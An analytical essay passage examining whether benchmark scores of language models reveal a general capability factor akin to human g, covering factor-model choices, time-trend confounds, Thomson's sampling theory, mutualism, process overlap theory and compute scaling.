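The missing scores make this component harder to interpret. Epoch AI included models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. The analysis covered at least 18 benchmarks, so a model with eight scores had more than half of its results filled in. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, which may strengthen the general component. It may also strengthen the second component, because gaps in a Claude model's scores will be filled using scores from similar Claude models.

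### One set of correlations, three descriptions

Whether a study reports one factor or several depends partly on how the researchers choose to describe the correlations. Suppose there are nine tests, three each in mathematics, coding and reading. Tests in the same subject correlate at 0.81, and tests in different subjects correlate at 0.52. At least three statistical models reproduce these correlations exactly.

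| Model | Loadings | Same group | Different groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated factors | 0.9 on the group's factor; the factors correlate at 0.64 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.52 |
| Hierarchy | 0.9 on the group's factor, which has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52 |
| Bifactor | 0.72 on a general factor and 0.54 on an uncorrelated group factor | 0.72² + 0.54² = 0.81 | 0.72² = 0.52 |

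A researcher using a correlated-factors model could report that three abilities explain 81% of the variance. With a bifactor model, the same researcher would report that a general factor explains 52% and the group factors another 29%. With principal component analysis, the first component would explain 64%. None of these reports would be wrong, and researchers could not determine which of the three models in the table to prefer by further analyzing the nine tests' correlations.

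The data can still rule out some models. A single factor without groups can't produce both 0.81 and 0.52 when all the tests have the same loading. A hierarchy is also more restrictive with more groups. With six, it has to reproduce 15 correlations between group factors from only six loadings. In practice, though, these models often fit almost equally well.

### Prediction as a test

Adding factors never reduces the variance explained in the data used to fit them, even if the extra factors capture only noise. Predicting data not used in the fitting is a stricter test, because a factor model that has fitted noise will tend to do worse. Hardy and colleagues ran this test on individual questions from their six benchmarks, repeating it over many random selections of questions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a factor model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of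 being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-out data (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six uncorrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

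The best-fitting model was among the worst at prediction. Hardy and colleagues also found that flexible models could still fit well after they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, so a good fit is weak evidence that the groups are real. They preferred the bifactor model. In one set of its results, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The factors specific to instruction following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four benchmarks were all below 0.30. Once the general factor is removed, most of these benchmarks provide little reliable information about a separate ability.

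The gap in prediction between 0.94 and 0.73 may come from how the researchers estimated each model's scores, because the hierarchy and the six correlated factors fit the correlations about equally well. Six uncorrelated factors tied for the best prediction, although that model wrongly assumes that skill on one benchmark is unrelated to skill on any other. It can still predict well because an AI model's overall level on a benchmark is enough to predict many of its answers there.

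To find out how general the abilities are, researchers have to withhold whole benchmarks, preferably of an unfamiliar kind, and compare how well one factor and several factors predict the withheld results. Kearns withheld whole subtasks but did not vary the number of dimensions. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons to compare a single score with individual benchmarks, but not with a profile of several abilities.

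## How much of the factor comes from the choice of models, dates and tests?

Newer language models do better than older ones on nearly every benchmark. That alone makes scores on different benchmarks correlate, so when a sample mixes old and new models, part of any general factor found in it comes from the difference in their ages.

For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer measured how much of the variance in scores a steady rise over time would explain. The share ranged from 47% for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, to 72% for GPQA Diamond. A test's correlation with release date is the square root of its share, which gives 0.69 for GSM8K and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. With release date in place of g, Spearman's model implies that the two tests would correlate at 0.69 × 0.85, or 0.58, even if they had nothing in common except that scores on both rose over time.

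Tests can also correlate among models of the same age. After subtracting the time trend from both tests, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.47 between what remained. The two parts combine like this:

total correlation = 0.69 × 0.85 + 0.47 × √(0.53 × 0.28) = 0.58 + 0.18 = 0.76

The numbers 0.53 and 0.28 are the shares of variance that date doesn't explain. So about three quarters of the correlation between these two tests is associated with date.

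The 0.58 reflects real progress, because date stands in for everything that changed from one year to the next, such as more computation, better data and better training methods. But a benchmark would also correlate highly with anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as spending on data centres, so the 0.58 is weak evidence that two tests draw on the same ability.

### What remains without the trend

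Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models from December 2025. Most of the scores came from the companies' own reports, and he found only 246 of the 546 possible scores. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The first component explained 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores.

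He then fitted a straight line over time to each benchmark and repeated the analysis using only how far each model's score fell above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance. On four benchmarks (without GPQA Diamond) and 22 models, removing the trend lowered this share from 93% to 81%. Models that score well for their age on one test therefore tend to do so on the others. This is the study's best evidence for a general dimension, because a steady rise in all the scores could not produce this pattern.

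But the fall from 90% to 77% understates the effect of date. The 77% is a share of the variance that remained after subtracting the trend, and only 28% to 53% of the original variance remained, depending on the benchmark. The general component without the trend is therefore somewhere between 22% and 41% of the original variance. Even that may include some effect of date, because subtracting a straight line does not fully remove a curved trend.

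### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around 2023 and has since declined, as companies moved from simply building larger models to using more varied designs. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on the four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
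| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last figure comes from only four models. With so few models, two unrelated tests have a squared correlation of one third on average, and the first component of four unrelated tests would usually account for more than half of the variance. A single correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.90 to 0.98. Krakauer treats this period's result as only descriptive.

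The figure could also have fallen without any specialisation, because the later models were closer together in overall ability. Suppose a common factor accounts for 90% of the variance on each of four tests. The tests then correlate at 0.9, and the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. In a group of models whose standard deviation on the common factor is a third as large, the variance from that factor falls to a ninth, from 0.9 to 0.1, while the variance specific to each test stays at 0.1. The correlation drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.5, and the first component's share to 62.5%, although the tests still measure the same things.

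Something like this may have happened. Krakauer also put each model's general score on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 2 70B Chat (July 2023) scored 0, GPT-4 scored 58, and two of the later models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, scored 100.

His better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. The earlier period lasted 13 months, so a trend over time could have raised its share. He rules this out because he takes each period to have lasted only about six months. The samples are also too small to establish a difference. The two shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and with seven models the confidence intervals for single correlations of those sizes are 0.46 to 0.99 and −0.09 to 0.95.

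When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. As he points out, this doesn't rule out a decline, because the weak early models stay in the sample and keep the spread of scores wide. The weights of the five-benchmark component barely changed when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. Krakauer emphasizes that the component rotated by 6.4 degrees, but two directions that close have a cosine of 0.994. The factor may still have weakened, but these data aren't enough to show that it did.

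### Does the factor hide specialisation?

After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the mean of all ten was −0.24. He concluded that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component makes the average correlation negative even if there is no specialisation.

To see why, call a model's standardised scores on k tests z₁ to z_k. If the first component gives every test the same weight, removing it leaves a residual for each test:

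eᵢ = zᵢ − (z₁ + … + z_k) / k

Each residual is the model's score on that test minus its own average across the tests. The residuals of every model must therefore add up to 0, and a sum that is always 0 has no variance. The variance of a sum is the total of the separate variances plus the covariances of all k(k−1) ordered pairs. If each residual has variance v and the average covariance is c, then

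kv + k(k−1)c = 0, so c / v = −1 / (k−1)

The ratio c / v is the average correlation, and for five tests it is −0.25. Krakauer's benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so his −0.24 is almost exactly what the subtraction produces by itself. The subtraction makes the average correlation negative because no model can be above its own average on every test. Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires whose scores add up to a fixed total. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, examined why more than half of the correlations between such scores are negative.

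Only the average is fixed, so particular pairs can still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval had 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had −0.80. If the residuals were pure noise, a correlation from 19 models would usually fall between about −0.63 and 0.23. The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed only the time trend, which doesn't force any correlation to be negative. MATH and GPQA Diamond then correlated at 0.86, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.90, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at 0.47, the lowest of all the pairs. The benchmarks do seem to form two clusters, but a model that is good at GSM8K for its age also tends to be good at GPQA Diamond, whereas a trade-off would make it tend to be worse.

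Parallel analysis can't rule these clusters out, although it retained only one component. The eigenvalues of five tests add up to 5, and the first was 4.50. The other four therefore totaled 0.50, so the second could not have reached the 1.48 needed to retain it.

The meaning of the clusters is less clear. Krakauer calls them reasoning and execution, but MATH and GPQA Diamond are also the harder tests, and tests of similar difficulty can cluster even if the models differ in only one ability. The formula behind the ECI shows this for an easy test with a difficulty of 1, a hard test with a difficulty of 3, a slope of 1 for both, and three models with capabilities of 0, 2 and 4.

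| Test | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Hard | 5% | 27% | 73% |

The middle model beats the weak one by 46 points on the easy test but by 22 on the hard test. The strong model beats the middle one by 22 points on the easy test and 46 on the hard test. After subtracting each model's average, the middle model looks like a specialist in easy tests, even though the formula gives it a single ability. Several easy tests and several hard ones would form two clusters in the same way.

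Krakauer argues that the trade-offs are real because the residual correlations for four of the six pairs among his four benchmarks kept the same sign in both middle periods. But all four were negative, as expected when the average has to be about −0.33. On five benchmarks, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods, so at least one of the clusters is not stable in samples of seven models.

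### Frontier models in 2026

If the factor came mostly from mixing old and new models, it should shrink a lot in a sample of recent ones. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 leading models from ten companies. The scores correlated at 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.85. In a stricter set of 23 models, with one version per release, the correlation was 0.65. Coding and science scores therefore still correlate among recent models, but these models came out over 21 months, from June 2024 to March 2026, and Amin didn't remove the time trend. The companies also reported most of the scores themselves.

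Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used more tests and more consistent data, taken on 6 July 2026 from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every benchmark itself in the same way. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting). Every rank correlation between benchmarks was positive, with a mean of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The 79.4% figure is hard to reconcile with a steady decline from 64% in late 2024, though the tests and the mix of models are different.

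Zhu then removed a straight-line trend with date, as Krakauer had. In a model with three factors, the first factor's share of the variance that all three explained fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so date may have no effect on the share or a very large one. Parallel analysis still indicated a single factor after the adjustment. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, 89 rows remained, and the share before the adjustment was 90.2%, up from 74.5%. The share is weak evidence because it changed so much and the sample is so small.

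In the same study, Zhu ran a test that the research in the last section lacked, withholding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. Four of the benchmarks measure paid professional work or tasks with many steps, such as handling a bank's customer requests. For these four, the average explained 77% of the variance in the withheld scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best, and it was about as large for the other eight benchmarks. With methods based on decision trees, however, the average predicted better. The average therefore provides most of what these benchmarks can predict about one another, and extra dimensions add a little at best. Zhu never withheld all four work benchmarks together, so the prediction might be worse for a kind of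 work unlike any of the other benchmarks.

### Ceilings and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Small errors then decide the order of those models, which lowers the correlation with other tests among them. In Amin's data, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states the general rule that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If a sample also contains much weaker models, the correlation can stay high even though the test no longer distinguishes the best ones. The number of saturated benchmarks depends on the cutoff. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) counts one with a margin of 2% below the ceiling, three with 5% and six with 10%.

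Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can raise or lower the correlations between tests. If it helps some models on only one test, it distorts the ranking on that test and lowers its correlation with the others. The correlations rise if certain companies prepare their models more thoroughly for every test, because those models then score higher on all of them.

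*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) provides some evidence of the first effect. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematical problems, but the two rankings agreed much better after every model had received the same brief training on each benchmark. Uneven preparation had therefore hidden some of what the two tests have in common. It is unknown whether the same would happen with tests as different as mathematics and vision. In Zhu's price index, leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). This suggests that a few bad tests don't distort the ranking much, but the comparison can't detect an advantage that extends to all the tests.

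### Which models and which tests

Near-duplicate models can raise or lower the correlations between tests. Many copies of a very weak or very strong model raise them by widening the spread of scores, while many copies of average models lower them by narrowing it. Duplicates always make a sample look larger than it is, so confidence intervals come out too narrow. This is why Ilić and Gignac discarded models that were too similar to others.

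The way researchers handle missing scores affects the strength of the general dimension. Filling the gaps from similar models, as Epoch AI did in its component analysis, tends to strengthen it. Dropping every model with a gap tends to weaken it, because the models with complete results are often prominent ones of similar strength. Calculating each correlation from the models that have scores on both tests avoids both problems, but then different correlations cover different ranges of models. For example, Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so the time horizons tend to correlate more strongly with other tests. *The Price of Intelligence* had too many missing scores to factor-analyse the correlations left after fitting one capability, so it leaves open whether there are several dimensions.

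The choice of tests probably raises the correlations. As Krakauer notes, people design benchmarks knowing what current models can do, and companies then optimise their models for the benchmarks that become well known. A test on which newer models did no better than older ones would probably seem faulty or uninteresting and fall out of use, so the surviving tests tend to follow the general trend. Some selection also works in the other direction. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them, and such tests may correlate less with the rest until developers start training for them.

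A factor can only be as general as the tests that go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues took the high loadings of all ten of their benchmarks as a sign that many standard tests measure much the same thing. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most human abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* says the lack of a comparable set for AI is partly why researchers have found conflicting numbers of factors in language models.

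Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A high correlation would be strong evidence that the factor extends beyond the tasks developers prepare their models for. But people outside the companies don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

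## What could make scores on different tests rise together?

Whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis produces a general factor on which they all load positively. The statistician Cosma Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations between five variables in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, although no common cause had produced the correlations. The question is therefore what makes the correlations between tests positive.

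Spearman proposed that every test draws on a single ability. Three later theories explain the same kind of correlations between scores without such an ability. Only Spearman's theory would supply the single quantity that the intelligence explosion argument seems to need.

### One ability or a thousand

The tests in Ilić and Gignac's data correlate at 0.73 on average. If every pair correlated at that level, each test would have a loading of 0.85 on g in Spearman's model. The simplest version of the model failed long ago for people, because similar tests correlated more strongly than g could explain. Most psychologists who accept g now add group factors for such tests. They have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size as causes of g, but none is generally accepted as the only one.

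In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general ability isn't necessary. His later "sampling theory" assumes a large number N of independent abilities. A test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. Suppose each ability has a variance of 1 and each test draws at random on a fraction p of them. The variance of a score is then pN. Two tests have p²N abilities in common on average, which is also their covariance, so

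correlation = p²N / √(pN × pN) = p

With 1,000 abilities and p = 0.73, each test uses 730 abilities and any two tests share about 533. The correlation between their scores is 533 / 730, or 0.73. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests would share only about 23 abilities, and those would matter no more than any others.

The theory also reproduces Spearman's ratios. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the correlation between two tests that draw on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of the abilities as √(pᵢ × pⱼ). This is the product of two loadings, √pᵢ and √pⱼ, just as in Spearman's model. The factor corresponds to the total of all 1,000 abilities, and this total correlates with each test at 0.85.

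### Shalizi's simulation

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's theory with 11 tests and 1,000 people. Each test used a random number of abilities from a common pool of 500, plus a random number of its own. All 2,766 abilities were independent, and he assigned each person's levels at random. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance in their scores, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. A standard statistical test gave no evidence that more than one factor was needed (p = 0.709).

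Each test's loading can be predicted from its overlap with the pool. The first test used 478 abilities from the pool and 28 of its own, so its correlation with the pool's total should be 478 / √(500 × 506), or 0.95. Its actual loading was 0.955.

That run's result was higher than average. When Shalizi repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance. He didn't offer the theory as a realistic picture of the mind, and he pointed out that its simulated scores pass the one-factor test too easily, since scores from real intelligence tests fail it. The scores of Ilić and Gignac's language models failed it too. For the theory to match either set of scores, tests of similar subjects would have to draw on similar abilities instead of a random selection.

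Tredoux objects that an ability which can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into parts. A programmer writing as jordantgh (2023) adds in *G Factor Thoughts* that a sum can be real, as height is, even though it is the sum of the lengths of the legs, torso and head. Both points are fair, and a total of many abilities could predict performance as well as a single ability would. But a total can rise in many ways, and two systems with the same total may have little in common.

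### Abilities that help one another grow

Another possibility is that abilities start out independent and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, called this mutualism and adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

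dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ) / Kᵢ

The level of ability i is xᵢ, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Its growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ stands for the resources it can use, such as the size of the brain system it depends on. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Without any help, growth slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ and stops there. With help, it stops at a higher level:

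xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The resources were independent random numbers with a mean of 3, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. The final levels of the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

Solving the second equation with these numbers shows where the factor comes from:

xᵢ = 0.95 × (Kᵢ + 0.2 × S)

S, the sum of a person's 16 resources, contributes to every ability, so people with a high S tend to be good at everything. The formula gives a correlation of 0.51 and a mean level of 12, four times the mean resource. With 12 abilities, an Mᵢⱼ of about 0.074 would be enough for a correlation of 0.73.

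S can be high for different reasons. One person may have exceptional resources for memory and another for language, and a third may have no weak points. When the researchers varied Mᵢⱼ at random so that about 5% of the values were negative, meaning that some abilities hindered others, the correlations were more spread out but the general factor remained. When they made abilities help each other more within four groups than between them, they obtained four group factors with a general factor above them.

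### A bottleneck

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) proposes that tests of almost every kind use some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, along with processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. As in Thomson's theory, each test uses its own selection of processes, but executive processes are shared by many more tests than the specific ones are.

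The theory also differs from Thomson's in how abilities combine. Within one domain, a strength can make up for a weakness. Across domains it can't, because the chance of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = P(meeting the executive demands) × P(meeting the specific demands)

Here are two imaginary test-takers.

| | Executive | Mathematical | Verbal | Mathematics test | Verbal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
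| A | 50% | 90% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 54% | 81% |

A is much better at mathematics, but B scores higher on both tests because A so often loses track of the task.

The neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues found something like this in people. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one side, until a sign showed which side to watch next. People with above-average scores on reasoning tests hardly ever ignored the sign, but people with low scores often did, even though they could repeat the rule correctly afterwards.

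Kovacs and Conway argue that g is a result of the correlations, not their cause. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises things like income and education but doesn't produce them. Their theory predicts weaker correlations among people whose executive processes work well, because these processes then limit their scores less. Similarly, if weak language models fail at everything because they misread questions or lose their place, scores should correlate less among models that no longer make these mistakes. Krakauer's figures for recent models would fit this prediction but are too uncertain to confirm it.

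### What differs between language models?

Krakauer suggests that the factor would be closer to a real general ability if it came from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use, and closer to a mere statistical pattern if it came from shared training text or from the trend over time. But a feature that is identical in all models can't explain why some score higher than others, so neither a shared architecture nor shared text could produce the correlations unless something else differed between the models.

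Text from the web covers almost every subject, so a developer who trains on more of it, or filters it better, gives the model more history, mathematics and code at the same time. Scores on all three would rise together even if learning one subject did nothing for the others. The architecture may have a similar effect, since a change that makes the network learn faster will usually make it learn everything faster.

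The best-documented difference is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 models that had not been instruction-tuned. They came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

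Ruan and colleagues then compared each component with compute, using the formula

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are constants for each family. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability within a family, but families differ in how much they gain and where they start. For the first component, this straight line had an R² above 0.9 within each family. Most families have only a few models, and with three models, two unrelated quantities would produce an R² that high about one time in five. But the same pattern recurs in families as different as BLOOM, which its developers trained on many languages, and StarCoder, which specialises in code. Chance is not a plausible explanation for all of them.

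This is better causal evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because the training method stays roughly constant while the scale changes. Compute seems to raise scores on many tests together. However, the second and third components were also generally linear in the logarithm of compute, so more compute changes several dimensions at once. Shalizi gives a comparable example with cars, where the main factor in their measurements is roughly size. Size explains why larger engines, more seats and higher prices tend to go together, even though they are separate features.

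Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks, using only ordinary benchmark scores and the results of weaker models. The prediction was accurate, so the benchmarks measure something that also affects performance on other tasks. But the prediction used several components, and programming contributed most, so it is not evidence for a single ability.

### Size, data and transfer

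Training compute is approximately 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and comparing models within the family can't separate their effects on scores.

Across unrelated models, Ilić and Gignac found that those with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Kearns's figures show roughly how much size matters. Removing its effect lowered the mean correlation between his subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If size correlates at s with every subtask, it contributes s² to each correlation, so

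(0.64 − s²) / (1 − s²) = 0.48

and s is about 0.55. Size alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.31, roughly half of what he found. The rest must come from other differences, such as the amount and quality of the training data or the training that follows.

Transfer, in which learning one skill makes a model better at another, would be the machine version of mutualism. If practice at programming improves a model's mathematics and vice versa, the two scores will rise together even if developers started with very different training material. High correlations don't show that transfer happens, because a developer who adds training material on both subjects would produce them too. Some training also makes models worse at other skills, as instruction tuning seemed to do for language modelling in Burnell and colleagues' data.

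The four theories can all be partly right about the same models. Extra compute might improve thousands of separate skills, some of which help others, while a few common processes limit performance on nearly every test.

### What correlations can't separate

With enough abilities, Thomson's theory can match Spearman's correlations to any desired precision. Van der Maas and colleagues found that when every ability helps every other equally, mutualism is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. They also found that some other versions of mutualism, such as one in which each ability helps only its neighbours in a circle, have no equivalent factor model. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions of a theory, but they can't show that a single ability exists.

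In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the scores themselves. If one factor determined everything except random error, language models' true scores on 12 tests would lie along a straight line in 12-dimensional space. Thomson's abilities would scatter them in all directions. Researchers could reduce the error by running each language model many times, which is hard to do with people. But Spearman's model also gives every test a part specific to that test, which would scatter the true scores too. The method could therefore rule out a single ability acting alone, but not a general ability accompanied by specific ones.

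### Experiments that could separate them

Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers studying language models could train several small models that are identical except for one narrow addition, such as extra practice at a single type of problem, and then give every model all the tests.

| Explanation | What the general factor is | Expected effect of improving one narrow ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
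| Single ability | The ability itself | Only tests that use the narrow ability improve |
| Sampling | The total of many independent abilities | A small gain on every test that uses it, which is 73% of them if tests correlate at 0.73 |
| Mutualism | Mostly the total of the resources | Its own tests improve first, and others follow as training continues |
| Process overlap | A summary of overlapping processes | Tests in its domain improve, unless an executive process is holding them back |

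In the mutualism example with 16 abilities, adding 1 to one ability's resource eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. The other abilities take time to rise, whereas under sampling the improved ability contributes to other tests immediately. Under mutualism, correlations between abilities should also start near zero and grow during training. Researchers could check this by training many models on different mixtures of text and testing them all at several stages.

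An experiment can distinguish Thomson's many abilities from one general ability only if the change it makes is narrow. If it improves 100 of his 1,000 abilities at random, each test will use about 73 of those 100, and all the scores will rise by similar amounts, just as they would if one general ability had increased. The effect of compute doesn't show which explanation is right for the same reason, since compute may improve almost everything.

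Studies of a model's internals could also help distinguish these explanations. In people, damage to one brain area can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence that people don't use one ability for both, although defenders of g can reply that the damage affected only specific abilities. In a language model, researchers can disable a small part of the network, measure the effect on every test, then restore that part and try another. If disabling any one of a few parts lowered all the scores, and disabling any other part lowered only one kind of score, that would favour a single ability or an executive bottleneck over random sampling, which predicts a very large number of small, overlapping effects.

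A mechanism that every test requires might still have nothing to do with the general factor. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a visual puzzle that can only be solved with colour vision. Among people with normal sight, colour vision does not explain who scores higher. Similarly, all language models may rely on some mechanism for reading the question and read it equally well. To test whether a mechanism contributes to the general factor, researchers would have to identify it in many models, measure how well it works in each, and check whether the models in which it works better also score higher on the factor.

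## Where does the comparison with human g mislead?

The comparison with human g holds in several respects. The mathematics is the same for people and language models, and both show a positive manifold. In both cases, the general factor also helps predict results outside the tests used to find it. Krakauer notes that independently constructed sets of human tests yield g factors, and that g strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. In language models, Ho and colleagues found that a single capability score predicts METR's time horizons well.

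A general factor is not a sign of a humanlike mind. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that report one in dogs, orangutans and deer.

The general factor in language models looks stronger than human g, with tests correlating at 0.73 on average in models and 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Much of that difference may come from the tests. People's scores contain more random error, which lowers correlations. Ilić and Gignac give a median reliability (the share of variance in a test's scores that is not random error) of 0.97 for their tests of language models. The manual for the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test for people, gives an average of 0.88, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Most of their tests were also verbal, which may have raised the average correlation. Even in people, the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60.

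When two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability estimates what the correlation would be without random error. For the language models, this gives 0.73 / 0.97, or 0.75. For the verbal Wechsler tests, it gives about 0.65 with the manual's reliability figure and 0.74 with the lower figure. On comparable tests, the general factor may therefore be about as strong in language models as in people.

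### People share a design, but models are products

Human g describes differences between members of one species. In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) criticised a theory that treated g as a mental mechanism for solving unfamiliar problems. They argued that g is a variable on which people differ, not a mechanism inside anyone's head. Researchers can find g only by comparing many people, whereas a single child learning to talk is enough to suggest that people have some mechanism for acquiring language. Borsboom and Dolan quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, who wrote that it "could never have been discovered with N = 1".

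Their example is birth weight. Suppose nobody could weigh babies, but birth weight affected later health, athletic ability and chances of survival. Factor analysis could then recover differences in birth weight from those three measures, and the factor would be a real common cause. Yet birth weight is the product of many different mechanisms in the body, not a mechanism itself.

This is a point of logic, so it applies equally to AI. Scores from 591 language models can't show what happens inside any one of them. A general mechanism may still exist, but evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments that disable parts of a network.

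Unlike people, language models can be near-copies of one another, because developers copy them, merge them and release slightly retrained versions. Ilić and Gignac's original list included two models whose names differed only in capitalization. But two larger samples, chosen with looser criteria than the final 591 models, gave very similar results, so near-copies probably didn't create the factor.

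A more serious difference is that developers decide which models are in the population. Suppose every existing model is exactly as good at coding as at writing, relative to the average, so that the two scores correlate at 1. Companies then release an equal number of specialists, each as far above average in one skill as it is below average in the other. If the specialists' scores have the same spread as the older models' scores, the correlation across all the models falls to 0, although none of the older models has changed. A general factor in language models therefore depends partly on which models companies have chosen to build.

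Psychologists score people against others of the same age, but most samples of AI models mix generations, and this mixing strengthens the general factor.

### Pigeons and the explanation of flight

A factor found within a species doesn't explain the gap between that species and another. Human g measures differences among people, so it doesn't explain why people can learn chemistry and law and chimpanzees can't. Writers on AI have compared using g to explain general intelligence with trying to invent the aeroplane by measuring how well individual pigeons fly. The pigeons' speed and turning ability might well correlate and yield a "flight factor", but having wings would contribute nothing to it because all the pigeons have them.

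Anything that raises everyone's score by the same amount disappears when researchers standardise the scores. Features that all human brains have and chimpanzee brains lack could therefore explain most of what people can do without appearing in g. Similarly, a factor found among today's language models may leave out whatever separates them from earlier or later AI systems.

Comparing people with chimpanzees is better evidence for general intelligence than g is, because people became better at a huge range of tasks that evolution never specifically prepared them for. But many changes to the brain could have caused this, and those changes need not amount to one quantity.

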